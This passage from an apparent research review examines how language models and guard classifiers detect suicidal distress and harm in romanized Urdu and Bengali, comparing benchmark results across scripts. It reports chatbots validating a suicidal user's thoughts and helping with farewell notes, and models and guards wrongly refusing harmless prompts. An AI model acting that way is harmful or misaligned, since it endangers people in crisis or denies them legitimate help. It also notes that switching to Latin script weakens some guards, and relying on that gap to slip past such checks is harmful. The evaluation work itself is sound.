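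The scoring rule may exaggerate some of the losses. Jamil and Rafi count an empty or wrongly formatted reply as a miss, so a model that ignored the instructions and responded with sympathy and a helpline number would score the same as one that failed to detect any distress. But the instructions also told the models what to look for. A chatbot in an ordinary conversation gets no such instructions and might miss more.

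### Why English words made detection worse

All seven models detected passive suicidal thoughts less often in Roman Urdu mixed with English than in pure Roman Urdu. The comprehension and coverage explanations, in their simple forms, don't predict this result, because English words should make a message easier to understand and safety training covers English best.

The model may be treating a mixed sentence as English and misreading the Urdu words in it. Romanized Urdu, like romanized Hindi, has words that look English, such as *main* and *the*. A sentence entirely in Roman Urdu contains more clues to its language.

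The English words in a message may also fail to reveal the writer's distress. If a writer uses English for everyday nouns and Urdu for despair, the model reads the harmless part most easily. Banerjee and colleagues found a related effect in their mixed-language questions, where words that signalled harm influenced the output less than they did in English.

The messages could also have lowered recall. All seven models received the same mixed versions, so if these sounded slightly more casual than the pure ones, every model's recall would fall. Bilingual reviewers checked that the meanings matched, but many of the example messages in the paper are mild, and a small change in tone could affect whether a mild message counts as a risk.

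Mixing does not always worsen results this much. It barely changed the results in *BanglaShield*, where the Bengali words stayed in Bengali script, and TigerLLM 9B's results were similar for Banglish and other romanized Bengali. The Roman Urdu result may therefore depend on which words the writers replaced.

### Models that scored higher in Roman Urdu than in English

In Jamil and Rafi's table, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Grok's reasoning model all have higher recall in pure Roman Urdu than in English when averaged over the four categories, which contradicts the paper's statement that recall is consistently highest in English. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 0.72 in English to 0.80 in pure Roman Urdu.

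Grok's average rose even though its recall for passive suicidal thoughts fell by 9 points, so its combined gain in the other three categories must have been more than 9 points. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that Grok was slightly safer in Roman Urdu and miss the drop in the category where a mistake could be fatal.

Higher recall may not mean better detection, because the benchmark contains no harmless messages and a model that answered "YES" to everything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 caught slightly more of the unsafe prompts in *BanglaShield* when they were in Latin letters, but it also flagged far more of the harmless ones, so it had mostly become more likely to flag prompts regardless of content. GPT-4o mini might have done the same in Roman Urdu, or it might have recognised more of the risks.

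Jamil and Rafi also argue that the failures reflect gaps in safety training, because instruction-tuned models and models that reason before answering held up better. This doesn't follow, because those models may also be better at reading Roman Urdu, and better comprehension would produce the same result.

### What an Urdu-script version would add

The benchmark has no version in Urdu script, so the drop in Claude's recall might be just as large there. This matters because in Singh's test of answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, nearly all the loss came with the change from English to Hindi.

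*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave the same crisis scenario different urgency labels depending on the language, while people's ratings stayed consistent.

The closest study that includes Urdu script is about hate speech. In *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026), five models labeled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in the model's own English translation. The share of posts whose label changed ranged from 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. The models labeled 2.4% to 9.9% of posts as normal in the original but harmful in English.

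Every model's label changed least often in the collections of Roman Urdu and mixed Roman Urdu posts. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Latin letters may narrow the gap between Roman Urdu and English, perhaps because Roman Urdu shares more words and tokens with English. If that also holds for distress, Claude might do even worse in Urdu script than in Roman Urdu.

There are good reasons not to rely on this. Each form of writing came from a different collection of posts, and the researchers converted the mixed collection's emotion labels into harm labels. The method can also hide misunderstandings, because if a model misreads a Roman Urdu post, its translation will contain the same mistake and the two labels will agree. When the researchers used Google Translate for a sample of 125 posts, three models' labels changed about as often as with their own translations, but the published results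 of that check do not separate Roman Urdu from Urdu script.

*BanglaShield* keeps the language constant, but it tests Bengali rather than Urdu. Its Severe level includes suicide and other high-risk requests. The table shows the share of Severe prompts that three guard models flagged.

| Guard model | Bengali script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 83.8% | 55.5% |
| IndicGuard | 83.6% | 48.5% |
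| Llama Guard 3 | 63.5% | 63.1% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed far more of the prompts at the most serious level when only the script changed. If a service used either guard to decide when to show crisis information, users who typed in Latin letters would see it less often. But that level covers more than suicide, and most of its prompts ask for help with something dangerous, so they may differ a lot from a message about despair.

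### How chatbots reply to people in distress

A model's "YES" or "NO" in a test doesn't show how it would reply to a user. It might recognise the risk and still respond badly, or answer "NO" in the test and respond kindly in conversation. The triage study by Khullar and colleagues found that models could restate a romanized message correctly and still misjudge its urgency.

No published study appears to have measured how chatbots reply to romanized messages about self-harm or abuse. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in Time, describes research on crisis conversations more generally, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to sources of help.

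The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios (2026), in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Such requests combine the two problems in this report, because a model has to detect the user's state of mind before it can identify why it should not simply do the task.

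*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gives an example from a simulated conversation in English with a suicidal teenage girl. By the twentieth turn, Grok 4.3 had given her crisis lines but had also validated her suicidal thoughts. A yes-or-no test of whether the model noticed the risk would probably give it a pass, and a search for helpline numbers would count the reply as safe, but both would miss the harmful validation.

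Developers are building support services that use Roman Urdu. *An AI-Powered Culturally Aware Chatbot for Stress Detection and Wellness Support* (2026) describes Sukoon, a chatbot for Pakistani university students that replies in English and Roman Urdu. Students fill in an assessment form before they chat, and the system adjusts its replies for low, moderate or high stress.

Its developers tested it with simulated messages about exams, family, money and teachers, and report that it responded appropriately every time. A tester also found the Roman Urdu natural. These checks were informal, and a fuller study with students, including a measure of emotional safety, is still to come. A made-up worry about exams is much easier to handle than a real student's indirect mention of suicide.

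### Harmless messages that models refuse

A refusal can also leave someone without the support they need. Evidence is mixed on whether romanization causes more wrongful refusals, and the effect depends heavily on the model and the kind of harmless message.

In *BanglaShield*, romanization made most systems slightly more likely to label harmless prompts unsafe. Llama Guard 3 was the main exception, with a much larger increase.

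| System | Harmless prompts flagged, Bengali script | Harmless prompts flagged, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Command A+ | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 10.6% | 4.7% |

The low figures for the six chat models are less reassuring than they look. Most of the harmless prompts are customer complaints, and few models would classify a complaint about a badly made product as dangerous. The researchers also collected only labels for these prompts, not replies.

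Hassan and Hossain used harder examples and did collect replies. Some of their harmless prompts are sensitive. In one, a person asks how to talk calmly with a friend whose constant negativity is affecting the person's own mental state. TigerLLM 9B refused more than half of the harmless romanized prompts in this study, though it flagged under 3% of those in *BanglaShield*. In some of these replies, the model may have been saying that it did not understand the prompt, since a phrase search can mistake that for a refusal. Either way, the user would not get the advice they asked for.

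Misspelling alone did not have this effect. When Hassan and Hossain added spelling mistakes but kept the Bengali script, TigerLLM refused 2 of 15 harmless prompts, the same number as in standard Bengali.

Adding a guard made wrongful refusals much more common in both scripts. On its own, Claude Opus 4.8 refused at most 1 of 15 harmless prompts in either script. With BanglaVeilGuard in front of it, the combined system refused 6 of 15 in each. The guard's training data included romanized Bengali, which may be why the refusal rate was the same in both scripts. The rate was highest for regional dialects, where the combined system refused 11 of 15 harmless prompts.

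Similarly, Zbib and colleagues found that ALLaM refused far more harmless requests in Arabizi than in standard Arabic.

Models wrongly refuse people who write in Indian languages more often than people who write in English, even in native script. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, models refused 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless prompts in English and a larger share in the Indian language in all 20 comparisons. In *IndicSafe*, Qwen and Llama models refused around 22% to 33% of harmless prompts in most of the South Asian languages tested, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the fewest. Both benchmarks used native script, so they don't measure how many more refusals Latin script would add.
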